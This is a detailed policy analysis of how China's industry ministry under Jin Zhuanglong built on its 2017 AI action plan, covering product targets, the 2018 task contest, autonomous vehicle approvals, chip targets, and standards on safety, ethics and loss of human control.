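# How Jin Zhuanglong's AI policy builds on MIIT's 2017 three-year AI action plan

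## The 2017 action plan and Jin Zhuanglong's time as minister

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets policy for manufacturing, telecommunications and the electronics and software industries. In December 2017 it issued the Three-Year Action Plan for Promoting the Development of a New Generation AI Industry (2018–2020), which set targets for Chinese industry to meet in listed products and technologies by 2020. Jin Zhuanglong, an aerospace engineer and former chairman of the state aircraft maker Comac, ran the ministry from July 2022 to early 2025. The plan had expired before he took office, and during his tenure large language models, which are not in the plan, became the main focus of AI.

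The ministry's AI documents under Jin share some vocabulary with the 2017 plan, but that alone is weak evidence that they build on it. The shared phrases could come from a higher authority, and a minister can preside over a policy he had little part in choosing. So it helps to know what the plan was for, what it committed anyone to, and where Jin was at the time.

### Where the plan came from

The action plan carries out part of the New Generation AI Development Plan, a national strategy to 2030 that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. According to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, the strategy has three stages. Chinese AI was to be in step with the advanced world level by 2020, some of it was to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.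 The State Council also set a target for the size of the core AI industry at each date: more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

MIIT's plan covers the years left before the 2020 deadline. According to its preamble, the plan is meant to implement the State Council plan and carry forward "Made in China 2025", the industrial strategy for moving Chinese manufacturing up the value chain. The ministry's release notice, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) prints ahead of the plan, cites the same two documents.

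The manufacturing strategy clearly influenced MIIT's plan. The State Council plan covers basic theory, public services, social governance and national defence, while MIIT kept to industry and focused mainly on integrating information technology with manufacturing technology. This fits the division of labour at the time, in which the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated AI strategy and academic research, while MIIT coordinated the testing and deployment of applications through think tanks and industry alliances.

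MIIT gave the plan no budget of its own. It pointed to existing funds, including the one for industrial upgrading under "Made in China 2025", and encouraged local governments and private investors to add to them. The plan set a long list of technical targets, but it did not repeat the State Council's 150 billion yuan target for the size of the industry or set a different one.

### The four tasks

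The Chinese text, MIIT's *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), groups the work under four tasks.

| Task | What it covers | Examples of targets for 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smart products | Eight product types | Chinese speech recognition at 96% average accuracy across several settings |
| Core foundations | Smart sensors, neural network chips, open-source platforms | A data-centre chip that performs 128 trillion 16-bit operations per second |
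| Intelligent manufacturing | Machine tools, robots and other equipment; new ways of running factories | Operating costs of digital workshops down 20%, product development time down 20% |
| Support systems | Training data, standards and testing, networks, cybersecurity | Broadband fit for industrial AI applications in over 90% of the country |

The eight products are intelligent connected vehicles (cars with automated driving and network links), service robots, drones, medical imaging systems, face and video recognition, voice interaction, machine translation and smart home goods. A company could sell any of them, and most do one job each.

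The core foundations are the parts and tools from which companies would build such products. A neural network chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. MIIT wanted one kind for training models in data centres and a low-power kind for devices such as phones and cars. The chips had to run at least one mainstream type of network, such as convolutional, recurrent or long short-term memory networks. The examples do not include the transformer, the design behind large language models, which was then only months old. The plan sets no numerical targets for the open-source platforms, which are the software frameworks and libraries developers use to write and train models. Training platforms were to support large clusters and varied hardware, and device platforms were to be light, modular and reliable.

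Under intelligent manufacturing, MIIT set targets for both machines and the factories that use them. Industrial 3D printers were to build more than 450 cubic centimetres an hour and run for over 240 hours without stopping. Smart factories were to cut their rate of defective products by 10% and improve their energy utilisation by 10%. In DigiChina's English translation, factories are instead to reduce their energy utilisation rate by 10%, which reverses the meaning. The translation also changes a target of developing more than ten kinds of smart logistics and warehousing equipment to opening more than ten facilities. The long translation is generally serviceable, but these slips affect the targets, which are the part of the plan that people quote.

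The support systems, which no single company was likely to build alone, are shared training data, technical standards and a third-party testing platform, 5G and industrial networks, and a platform for detecting and handling security threats to AI products.

The plan's targets varied greatly in how binding they were. One was a magnetic sensor that resolves one picotesla, which engineers have established ways to test. Several other sensor types were only to "improve significantly", which almost any outcome would satisfy. The accuracy percentages fall between the two. They look as firm as the picotesla target, but an accuracy figure means little without a specified test, and MIIT seldom specified one.

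### A worked example: medical imaging

The target for medical imaging shows the difficulty. It covers software that helps doctors read scans of the brain, lungs, eyes, bones, breasts, and the blood vessels of the heart and brain. By 2020, advanced Chinese systems were to reach a detection rate above 95% for typical diseases in these areas, with a false negative rate below 1% and a false positive rate below 5%.

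Take 1,000 scans that do show disease. On the usual definitions, the detection rate is the share of these that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. Every diseased scan is one or the other, so

detection rate + false negative rate = 100%.

A detection rate above 95% therefore allows fewer than 50 misses in the 1,000, while a false negative rate below 1% allows fewer than 10. Any system that meets the 1% limit detects more than 99% of cases, so the 95% requirement is redundant.

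The plan defines neither the detection rate nor the false negative rate, so MIIT may have had other definitions in mind. The false negative rate could mean missed cases as a share of all scans, including healthy ones. If 100 scans in 1,000 show disease and the system finds 95 of them, the five misses are 0.5% of all scans, which is under the 1% limit. Under this definition, any system that meets the 95% detection target also meets the 1% limit, as long as fewer than one scan in five shows disease. Alternatively, the detection rate might count individual lesions while the false negative rate counts patients. A system could then miss one of a patient's several nodules and still flag the patient correctly.

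The plan also doesn't specify which patients' scans should be used for testing. The false positive limit allows up to 50 false alarms per 1,000 healthy scans. If 10,000 people were screened and 100 of them were ill, a system right at the limits would catch 99 of the ill and raise 495 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy, so only about one alarm in six would be real. In a specialist clinic, where most patients sent for a scan are ill, a much larger share of the same system's alarms would be real. A developer could meet or miss all three targets depending on which hospital it chose for testing.

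The target still gave companies a rough idea of what MIIT wanted them to aim for. Judging whether any company had reached it would require a test set, definitions and an examiner. MIIT's next step was a scheme that provided at least the examiner.

### The 2018 task contest

In 2018 the ministry turned the plan's targets into a contest. The method is called *jiebang*, which means taking down a posted notice to accept the job written on it. MIIT's *新一代人工智能产业创新重点任务揭榜工作方案* (2018) sets out the rules, and its opening sentence explicitly cites both the State Council plan and the 2017 action plan as the documents it implements.

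Meng's *China to boost its 'national team'* describes the launch as a call for companies and research institutions to join a "national team" in 17 priority areas. *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*, an English version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the number at 16. Both figures are right because the seventeenth area is "other".

The contest was to run as follows:

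1. MIIT published the tasks, each with a description of the work and an expected result for 2020.
2. Companies, universities, research institutes or groups of them applied. An applicant had to own the intellectual property in its product and promise to finish on time.
3. Provincial industry departments, centrally owned state enterprises and AI industry bodies vetted the applications and sent them on to the ministry, ranked in order of preference.
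4. MIIT brought in experts and testing organisations to review the applications and visit the applicants. It would select, as a rule, no more than five per sub-field. Technical merit was not the only criterion, since the ministry also weighed how the industry was spread across regions.
5. The selected organisations did the work, with expert reviews along the way.
6. Those that finished could ask for a final assessment by accredited third-party testers. MIIT would then name the successful ones, normally at most three per sub-field, and promote and support them.

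The rules mention no prize money. Local governments were encouraged to give participants preference for funding and projects, but the ministry itself mainly offered its endorsement.

Most of the contest's expected results repeat the action plan word for word, and those that differ tend to be easier or vaguer. The plan had called for a vehicle computing platform able to support highly automated driving. The contest still expected the platform's standards to support this, but required the cars themselves to reach only conditional automation, in which a human must be ready to take over. It dropped the plan's targets of more than 20 demonstration projects for service robots and 90% market penetration for smart televisions. Ministry officials may have thought some targets out of reach by then, or unsuited to a contest between individual applicants, since one television maker can hardly be responsible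 for the whole market.

The three imaging percentages stayed the same and still had no definitions. But the application form has a column for applicants to explain what each indicator means and under what conditions they measured it, next to their current level and their own target for 2020. This partly makes up for the missing definitions, but it lets each applicant propose its own measure. Expert reviewers and outside testers could have imposed a common one. Outsiders had no way to check, because according to the form, the indicator values would not be published.

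Little information is available about the outcome. The carmaker Chery announced that MIIT had released a list of selected organisations and that its vehicle communication system was on it. Chery says recruitment began in December 2019, but it probably meant 2018, because the application forms carry that year and a national work conference on industry and information technology in December 2018 already had the contest on its programme for 2019. The ministry's own list is hard to find, as is any list of the organisations that passed the final assessment. Without these lists, it is impossible to tell whether, for example, an imaging system ever met the three percentages under test.

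As the plan neared its end, Wang Zhijun, a vice minister at MIIT, put the core AI industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, with more than 2,600 companies, according to China Services Info's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). That is about a third of the State Council's target for 2020. The figure is poor evidence about the action plan, because the plan had no target for industry size and such totals depend heavily on which companies count as "core". Wang also called China's image and voice recognition world-class. The action plan sets that goal for those products alongside percentage targets, but it is much easier to declare the general goal achieved than the percentages.

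### Jin's dates in office

Miao Wei was minister when MIIT issued the plan, and Jin had no post at the ministry. He had moved in 2017 from Comac to the office of the Party commission that coordinates civilian and military industry, where he stayed until 2022.

Jin became the ministry's Party secretary on 29 July 2022, succeeding Xiao Yaqing. In a Chinese ministry, the Party secretary heads the group that makes the main decisions, while "minister" is the government title. One person usually holds both posts. Li Lecheng replaced Jin as Party secretary on 28 February 2025, after Jin had been out of public view for some months, but Jin remained minister until 30 April. A document that MIIT issued in early 2025 therefore formally falls within Jin's term, but he may have had nothing to do with it.

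The Party later expelled Jin for what it called serious violations of discipline and law. The Central Committee confirmed the decision at the plenary session that closed on 29 October 2026, according to the date in Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reported that the session confirmed 33 expulsions.

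Jin therefore arrived at the ministry nineteen months after the action plan's period had ended, and the deadlines for all its AI targets had passed under his predecessors. The higher-level State Council plan was still in force, with eight years left to run and its 2025 goals not yet due.

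## What later policy documents kept from the 2017 goals and product list

All eight products in the 2017 plan still appear somewhere in MIIT's policy under Jin, but most are no longer classed as products. This is clearest in the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which MIIT and three other bodies issued in June 2024. The guidelines sort the AI standards that China intends to write into seven parts, one of which covers products and services. That part has five main entries: robots, vehicles and other conveyances, mobile terminals such as phones, digital humans (computer-generated characters that talk and move), and smart services, many of which run on large models.

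Only robots and vehicles come directly from the 2017 product list. Speech, machine translation and biometric recognition are now under "key technologies", along with large models. Healthcare is now one of the industries that apply AI.

The guidelines sort standards into categories rather than list what the ministry wants companies to make, so a product missing from them may still have had support. Smart home goods, for example, have no entry in the guidelines, but the application form had a tick-box for them when MIIT invited companies to submit model AI projects in July 2024. The table below therefore also draws on that form and on "Robot+", a 2023 plan for using robots in more industries.

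| Product in 2017 | Main target for 2020 | Place in policy, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connected vehicles | A computing platform that supports highly automated driving | Widened: a pilot for approving whole cars and letting them on the road |
| Service robots | Mass production of home and public service robots | Widened: "Robot+" and a separate policy for humanoid robots |
| Drones | Camera mount accurate to 0.005 degrees; obstacle avoidance in all directions | Absorbed into logistics and aviation |
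| Medical imaging | Detection rate above 95% for typical diseases | Absorbed into AI-aided diagnosis, medical equipment and "smart healthcare" |
| Video identification | Over 97% of faces detected and over 90% correctly recognised in complex moving scenes | Absorbed into computer vision, biometrics and security devices |
| Voice interaction | 96% average accuracy for Chinese speech | Absorbed as a technology within phones, digital humans and services |
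| Translation | Over 85% accuracy between Chinese and English | Absorbed as one item under natural language processing |
| Smart home | Smart televisions at 90% of the market or more | Kept, but only as one type of smart device |

The move from products to technologies makes sense because a single large model can translate, answer questions and hold a conversation, but MIIT did not give that reason. The ministry was also grouping some products by technology before large models. In 2018 it classed imaging, face recognition, voice, translation and smart home goods as "intelligent understanding products" built on shared recognition techniques.

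The 2017 targets for drones describe a consumer model with a good camera. "Robot+" instead mentions drones that carry goods, and the 2024 guidelines do not name drones, although "conveyances" could include them. Much of the policy for drones moved to aviation, where officials speak of a "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft. In March 2024, MIIT and three other bodies issued a plan for general aviation equipment that covers delivery drones and electric air taxis.

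### Robots

Xinhua's *China to boost density of manufacturing robots* (2023) reported that MIIT and 16 other government departments released the "Robot+" plan in January 2023. Its main target was to double the number of manufacturing robots per worker between 2020 and 2025. It also called for more than 100 new robot technologies and solutions, and more than 200 uses to serve as models, across ten fields.

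The 2017 plan called for service robots to clean, keep old people company, help with rehabilitation and disability, teach children, inspect equipment, guide visitors, fight fires and assist surgeons. MIIT kept all of these uses in some form in "Robot+" and added many more, from milking cows to installing prefabricated building parts. For some of the original uses, it also moved from developing robots to putting them to work. In 2017 the ministry wanted working prototypes of medical and rehabilitation robots by 2020. In 2023 it encouraged hospitals to perform surgery with robots and to set up standard operating rooms for them.

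The overlap is weak evidence that "Robot+" drew on the 2017 AI plan, because almost any list of useful robots would include cleaning and care of the elderly. According to MIIT, "Robot+" implements the robot industry plan for 2021–2025, which MIIT and other bodies had issued on 21 December 2021, seven months before Jin arrived. "Robot+" does not cite the 2017 plan.

Later policy added humanoid robots, which the 2017 plan never mentions. MIIT's guidelines of October 2023 aimed for a preliminary "innovation system" by 2025 and two or three humanoid robot companies with global influence, according to Xinhua's *China eyes innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023). By 2027 the country was to have a safe and reliable supply chain for them. The guidelines emphasize electronics and car factories, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development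 of Humanoid Robots* (2023). They also cover healthcare, services, farming and logistics, as TechNode's *China sets ambitious plans to mass produce humanoid robots by 2025* (2023) noted. So the ministry now hoped that one general-purpose machine could do some of the jobs for which it had listed separate robots in 2017, and it gave factories more prominence than homes.

### Connected vehicles

The connected vehicle is the easiest product to follow from 2017 to the present, because companies need official approval to put one on the road. Chinese standards grade cars by how much of the driving they do themselves, and level 3 is conditional automation. At level 4, high automation, the car must drive itself in its permitted conditions without relying on a person to take over.

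The 2017 plan set no automation level for the cars themselves, and in the 2018 task contest MIIT asked for only level 3. It suggested that applicants report how many times per kilometre a human had to intervene and how far the system had driven on roads, but set no minimum standard for either.

In February 2020, before the 2017 plan's 2020 deadline had passed, eleven ministries and agencies, including MIIT, published a smart vehicle strategy that set a later deadline for automated cars. They planned for level 3 cars to be in mass production and level 4 cars to be on the market in specific environments by 2025. The law firm Han Kun describes the strategy in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (2023), its commentary on the vehicle pilot that MIIT launched under Jin, and sees the pilot as support for those 2025 goals. If that is right, the pilot builds most directly on the 2020 strategy and at most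 indirectly on the 2017 plan.

MIIT and the ministries responsible for police, housing and transport announced the pilot on 17 November 2023. It was the first scheme to admit level 3 and level 4 cars, according to Hogan Lovells' *China opens road for L3 and L4 autonomous driving under pilot scheme*. Han Kun describes the procedure in detail:

1. A carmaker applied together with an organisation that would operate the cars, such as a robotaxi company. They needed the consent of the city where the cars would run and a recommendation from the province.
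2. The four ministries chose which applicants could go ahead.
3. The carmaker tested its model in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, and MIIT then decided whether to approve it.
4. The operator could run approved cars on designated roads only, using technical means such as electronic fences to keep the automated function off everywhere else.

Even a level 4 car needed a trained safety operator in the driver's seat. The operator's company had to buy at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance per car. If the automated car was liable for a crash and the insurance did not cover all the damage, that company paid the rest and could then claim the money back from a carmaker or software developer that was at fault.

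None of this has a counterpart in the 2017 plan, which treats the connected car as an engineering problem and addresses law only in a general line about studying AI legislation. In January 2024, MIIT and four other ministries launched another pilot, closer to the 2017 plan, to link cars to roadside equipment and cloud computing. The plan's goal was to have vehicle networks in key areas by 2020.

Of the 29 consortia that applied, the ministries selected nine and approved cars from two, according to the news site 环球网. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China grants approvals to nine automakers for public trials* named BYD, Nio and SAIC among the nine. Selection let the nine begin the approval process, but they still needed approval for a particular model.

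The first two approvals came on 15 December 2025, more than seven months after Jin ceased to be minister. Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) reported that one sedan, from Changan, can drive itself within a single lane in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, can do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Consumers could not buy the approved versions but could hail rides in them.

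In October 2026 these were still the only two approved models, according to IT之家's *首批L3级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝SL03汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗* (2026). Guo Shougang, head of MIIT's car industry department, said that month that work on a second batch was under way (钛媒体, *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行*, 2026). Other companies have only testing permits. Volkswagen obtained one in Hefei, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026), and BYD may now test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

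The ministry expected conditional automation by 2020 and first approved it for two models five years later. The technology was less delayed than this gap suggests, because the contest was for working systems and demonstrations, which don't require market approval. By the end of 2023, Chinese authorities had issued more than 5,200 licences for tests and demonstrations, and cars had covered 88 million kilometres in road tests, according to the newspaper 中国电子报. It is harder to say whether anyone built the platform that the 2017 plan wanted, because a platform can "support" high automation on paper long before a car uses it safely.

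### Chips, computing power and large models

MIIT kept the task contest as a way of setting technical goals. It ran one for AI in 2021, before Jin's tenure, and another for "future industries" in 2023. The 2023 contest covered the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and general AI. Its notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), has the same limits on entrants and winners as the 2018 contest.

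The reuse of task contests is weak evidence that MIIT was still following the 2017 plan, because by 2025 China's top leadership supported the method. MIIT's *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) cites Xi Jinping's instructions on such contests and names a 2024 set of opinions on future industries as the document this contest implements. The contest covers quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen, while AI had a separate contest that year.

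The chip targets are more informative because MIIT set one each time for chips that train AI models in data centres. All of these targets are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Document | Deadline | Target for a training chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 action plan | 2020 | 128 trillion operations per second, and over 1 trillion per watt |
| 2021 contest | 2023 | 128 trillion, using at most 400 watts |
| 2023 contest | 2025 | At least 500 trillion, with at least 128 GB of memory |
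| 2025 contest | 2027 | At least 90% of the performance of internationally advanced chips |

The 2021 target, from the *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, repeats the speed of the 2017 plan with a deadline three years later. It is also easier on efficiency. A chip that performs 128 trillion operations per second on 400 watts manages

128 ÷ 400 = 0.32 trillion per watt,

about a third of what the ministry had wanted by 2020. The 2021 chip also had to handle more precise arithmetic, which takes more power, so the two are not quite the same product. Still, a ministry that believed its 2020 target had been comfortably met would probably have asked for more.

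Under Jin, MIIT raised the chip speed target to 500 trillion operations per second, about four times the original, and added a target for whole computing clusters. By 2025, a cluster was to link at least 1,024 chips and perform more than 500 quadrillion operations per second. This matches the chip target, since 1,024 chips at that speed would total 512 quadrillion. The cluster also had to resume interrupted training within minutes for models based on the transformer, a design that the 2017 plan did not include among its examples.

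In October 2023, MIIT and five other bodies set a target for China's total computing power, which the 2017 plan had not done. Their action plan for computing infrastructure aimed for more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), with 35% of the capacity for AI. This new kind of goal treats computing power as infrastructure that the whole country needs.

The *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* sets the 2027 chip target at 90% of the performance of advanced foreign chips. A relative target will not go out of date as a fixed number would, but whether a chip meets it depends on which foreign chip the examiners choose and when they compare the two.

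### Accuracy targets

None of the 2017 plan's accuracy percentages appears in "Robot+", the 2024 standards guidelines or the 2024 call for projects. "Robot+" gives numbers of robots, technologies and uses, and the standards guidelines give numbers of standards and companies.

MIIT continued to set measurable technical targets. The humanoid robot tasks in its 2023 contest are as exact as anything in the 2017 plan. MIIT wanted control software for a body with at least 28 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) that could walk at 4 km/h and run at 9 km/h on level ground. The electronics that drive each motor had to weigh less than 210 grams and reach a peak efficiency of at least 95%. The 2025 contest requires large models to begin answering within 200 milliseconds.

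The difference arises partly because the 2017 plan was both a broad policy and a list of specifications, whereas under Jin the ministry put most of its specifications in the contests. The numbers also now mostly describe machines and computing systems, and much less often how well a single-purpose program recognises something. One brain–computer task in the 2023 contest requires commands to be entered with high accuracy but gives no percentage.

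### The 2018 and 2024 calls for projects

MIIT twice asked provinces and central state-owned companies to nominate model AI projects, once a few months after the 2017 plan and once under Jin. Because the same ministry wrote both calls for much the same purpose, comparing them is a good way to test whether MIIT presented its later policy as a continuation of the plan.

MIIT opened its 2018 call by stating that it was meant to speed up implementation of the action plan. The call had three headings (smart products, industry uses and support systems), and MIIT named all eight products under the first. The July 2024 call has four headings (technical base, industry uses, equipment and products, and support). MIIT does not mention the action plan anywhere in it, including the long application form, and instead cites Xi's statements on "new industrialization" (the Party's programme for upgrading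 industry through technology) and the central leadership's decisions on using AI to empower it.

The plan had expired by then, so MIIT had no particular reason to cite it. But MIIT also left out the State Council's strategy, which ran until 2030. It cited neither in the later "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, naming the recent national "AI+" policy as the basis instead.

The two calls overlap more than the citations suggest. Under "support", both ask for training and test data, ways of evaluating AI, and security. Both also include chips and development platforms, which the 2018 call classed as products and the 2024 call places in the technical base, along with large models for particular industries. The 2024 form has boxes for robots, smart home goods, security devices and medical equipment, as well as new ones for AI phones and AI computers.

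The biggest change was in the technology's intended users. In 2018 the industry heading extended to finance, farming, health, education and social security. In 2024 it listed ten branches of manufacturing, from steel to electronics, and the ministry encouraged manufacturers to lead the applications with AI companies as partners. Applicants also had to state whether their project used a large model and, if so, its source, its number of parameters and the country it belonged to.

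## Standards and safety language in the 2017 plan and in later documents

In the 2017 plan, MIIT asked for an initial system of AI standards by 2020, in four groups. "Basic common" standards would cover matters that every industry shares, such as terminology. The other three groups would cover interconnection, security and privacy, and applications in particular industries. MIIT also wanted an independent platform for testing how intelligent, reliable and safe the main products were.

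In a separate passage on cybersecurity, MIIT called for work on finding vulnerabilities in products such as connected cars and smart home goods, testing their defences, and detecting and responding to attacks. Shared databases would record known vulnerabilities, risks and past cases. MIIT also wanted a platform by 2020 that could monitor and share information about threats, run tests and help in emergencies.

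The plan's word for both safety and security is *anquan*, which covers protection from accidents as well as from attack. Translators have to choose between the two English words each time, and CSET's translation of MIIT's 2024 standards guidelines sometimes uses both. In the 2017 plan, context usually makes the meaning clear. In the cybersecurity passage, *anquan* means defence against hackers. For factories that run continuous processes it means avoiding industrial accidents, and for surgical robots it means precise control that doesn't injure the patient. It is ambiguous in the passage on product testing, because a smart lock can be unsafe if it jams or if a thief can hack it.

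None of these uses concerns harm from an AI system that works as intended, such as unfair decisions about people, or from one that its operators can no longer control. MIIT treated AI much like other industrial goods, which should work properly and be hard to break into. The plan does not contain the Chinese word for ethics, *lunli*.

### Ethics in the State Council plan

The State Council plan came out five months before MIIT's and has a very similar list of standards: foundations, interoperability, industry applications, network security and privacy protection. MIIT's four groups are the same list with the last two merged, so MIIT probably took them from the State Council plan. If a later document uses these groups, they could come from either plan.

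The two plans differ sharply on ethics. According to DigiChina's translation, the State Council wanted the first ethical norms for AI in some areas by 2020, and an initial system of AI laws and norms by 2025. It called for research into who is liable when AI causes harm, and for a code of conduct for AI product designers. Evaluators were to consider interpretability, or whether people can understand how a system reaches its results. Regulators were to supervise both the design of AI and its use. The State Council also named "robot alienation" as a problem that countries should study together. The passage doesn't define the phrase, which probably refers to robots that come to act against human purposes.

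MIIT did not explain why it left all this out. The division of labour is a more likely explanation than timing, since the Ministry of Science and Technology was coordinating the wider strategy. Timing cannot be the reason, because the first ethical norms were due in 2020, the year MIIT's own plan ended. The ethics in MIIT's later documents cannot have come from the action plan.

### The 2020 and 2024 standards guidelines

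Ethics also entered China's AI standards before Jin arrived. In July 2020, two years earlier, five bodies including MIIT drew up a scheme with eight parts, the last being "security and ethics". CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021) is an English version. The table compares this scheme and its 2024 successor with the 2017 plan's four groups.

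| 2017 action plan | 2020 guidelines | 2024 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic common | Terminology, reference architecture, testing and evaluation | The same three, plus management and sustainability |
| Interconnection | No separate part; interfaces and data formats come under several technologies | No separate part, as in 2020 |
| Security and privacy | Security and ethics | Safety and governance |
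| Industry applications | 16 fields, including manufacturing, courts and gaming | 11 fields, with a separate part for manufacturing |
| No such group | Supporting technologies, platforms, key technologies, products | Basic support, key technologies, products |

The headings "basic common" and "industry applications" have the same Chinese names in the 2017 and 2024 documents. English readers can miss this because DigiChina translates the first as "basic commonality" and CSET translates it as "basic general purpose". But the match is only weak evidence that the 2024 document drew on the 2017 plan, since these are stock headings in Chinese standards work. MIIT's 2015 scheme for smart manufacturing standards also had a "basic common" part.

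The link between the 2020 and 2024 guidelines is much stronger. The 2020 text divides security standards into six kinds, from basic security to the security of products and applications. All six reappear in 2024 in the same order, with a few additions. MIIT's January 2024 draft also appears to retain a label from 2020. Its text calls the last part "security and governance", but one figure in CSET's translation uses the 2020 name, "security and ethics". Unless this is a translation error, MIIT's drafters were working from the 2020 scheme.

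Algorithm and model security was already a category before Jin. So was ethics, though the 2020 guidelines say little about it. They mention AI's effect on traditional morality and the legal order, and single out healthcare, transport and emergency rescue for research. The 2024 guidelines extend ethics to the whole life of an AI system, from development to operation. They call for standards on ethical risk assessment, ethics review, fairness, explainability and robustness (roughly, whether a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions).

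The other clear addition in 2024 is content identifiers, which mark material as AI-generated. CSET's translation also lists "safety labeling", but this may not be new. Elsewhere in the guidelines, MIIT uses the same Chinese term for labeling to mean annotating training data, and the 2020 guidelines already covered the security of annotation.

Some of the governance terms come from the State Council's 2017 plan rather than MIIT's. The State Council plan made traceability a principle for standards and called for attention to interpretability. Under Jin, such general aims became named standards to be drafted.

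Privacy, by contrast, had become less prominent by 2024. It was in the name of one of MIIT's four groups in 2017, and the 2020 guidelines had "security and privacy protection" as a heading, but the Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, does not appear in the text of the 2024 guidelines. Standards on data security may well cover it, and China had passed a law on personal information in 2021, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the ministry cared less about privacy.

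The 2020 and 2024 guidelines also cite different documents. In 2020 the five bodies cited the State Council's 2017 plan as a basis for their list of industries. In 2024 MIIT cited a national outline on standardisation and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China announced in October 2023. It cited neither the State Council's plan nor its own 2017 plan.

MIIT's role grew between 2020 and 2024. In 2020 it was listed last of the five issuers, after the Standardization Administration, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2024 it was listed first of four, and the science ministry was no longer among them. MIIT also put more of its own concerns into the final text. In the January draft, manufacturing was one of 13 industries. By June it had become a separate part called "empowerment of new-style industrialization",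 covering work from product design to marketing.

Dong Jian, one of the main drafters of the 2024 guidelines, told the state broadcaster CCTV that safety and governance standards could draw "technical red lines". But most Chinese standards are voluntary, so companies have to follow them only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

### Joint rules and the new committee

MIIT also signed several binding rules relevant to AI while Jin was minister, but other bodies led them.

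The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led MIIT and five other bodies in issuing interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in China and cover illegal content, discrimination, personal information and the sources of training data. Each ministry supervises within its own field under the measures.

Ten bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology and including MIIT, issued ethics review measures for science in general in autumn 2023. Organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive matters must set up a review committee. Outside experts must carry out a second review of some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health.

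CAC also led the labelling rules of March 2025, with MIIT listed second among the four issuers. The rules require AI-generated content to carry both labels that people can notice, such as text on an image, and hidden labels in the file's data. They are dated one week after Li Lecheng replaced Jin as Party secretary, so Jin probably had little to do with their release. But CAC had published a draft in September 2024, while Jin was still Party secretary.

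In December 2024, MIIT set up and led a new technical committee on AI standards. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) reported that it was the ministry's first such committee and would write and revise standards for AI-related industries. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reported that its 41 members include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Its remit covers model evaluation, datasets, software platforms, large language models and AI risk management. The 2017 plan had encouraged industry to take part in international standards work, and the committee gave the largest companies a role in writing domestic standards as well.

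MIIT did more on safety and ethics after Jin's tenure. In July 2025 the committee published a guide to safety governance standards for the ministry's industries, and in August MIIT and other departments published draft measures on managing AI ethics. Both appear in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAC, the planning commission and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), with CAC again listed first.

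### Loss of human control

The 2020 and 2024 standards guidelines and the three joint rules issued while Jin was minister do not address loss of human control over AI or catastrophic risk. The second review for highly autonomous systems comes closest, but it concerns dangers to safety and health in particular uses. The 2024 guidelines call for standards on how agents operate autonomously and how they cooperate with people. They do not list a standard for stopping an agent that ignores its instructions, although the general safety heading could cover one.

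MIIT says the guidelines implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to always remain under human control. But MIIT did not turn that principle into a category of standards.

In September 2024, while Jin was still minister, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed loss of human control over AI among future risks. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported that version 2.0 followed a year later and covered the full life cycle of AI rather than a static list of risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The absence of loss of control from MIIT's documents therefore reflects the ministry's focus on industry more than any general Chinese view that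 the risk is imaginary.

The lack of an agreed definition also makes it harder in practice to write a standard. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. The glossary separates two senses. In the first, a system fails to operate according to set rules or human wishes; in the second, people lose the ability to manage it. The first could include an ordinary software fault, so a standard that used the phrase without specifying the sense would be hard to test against.

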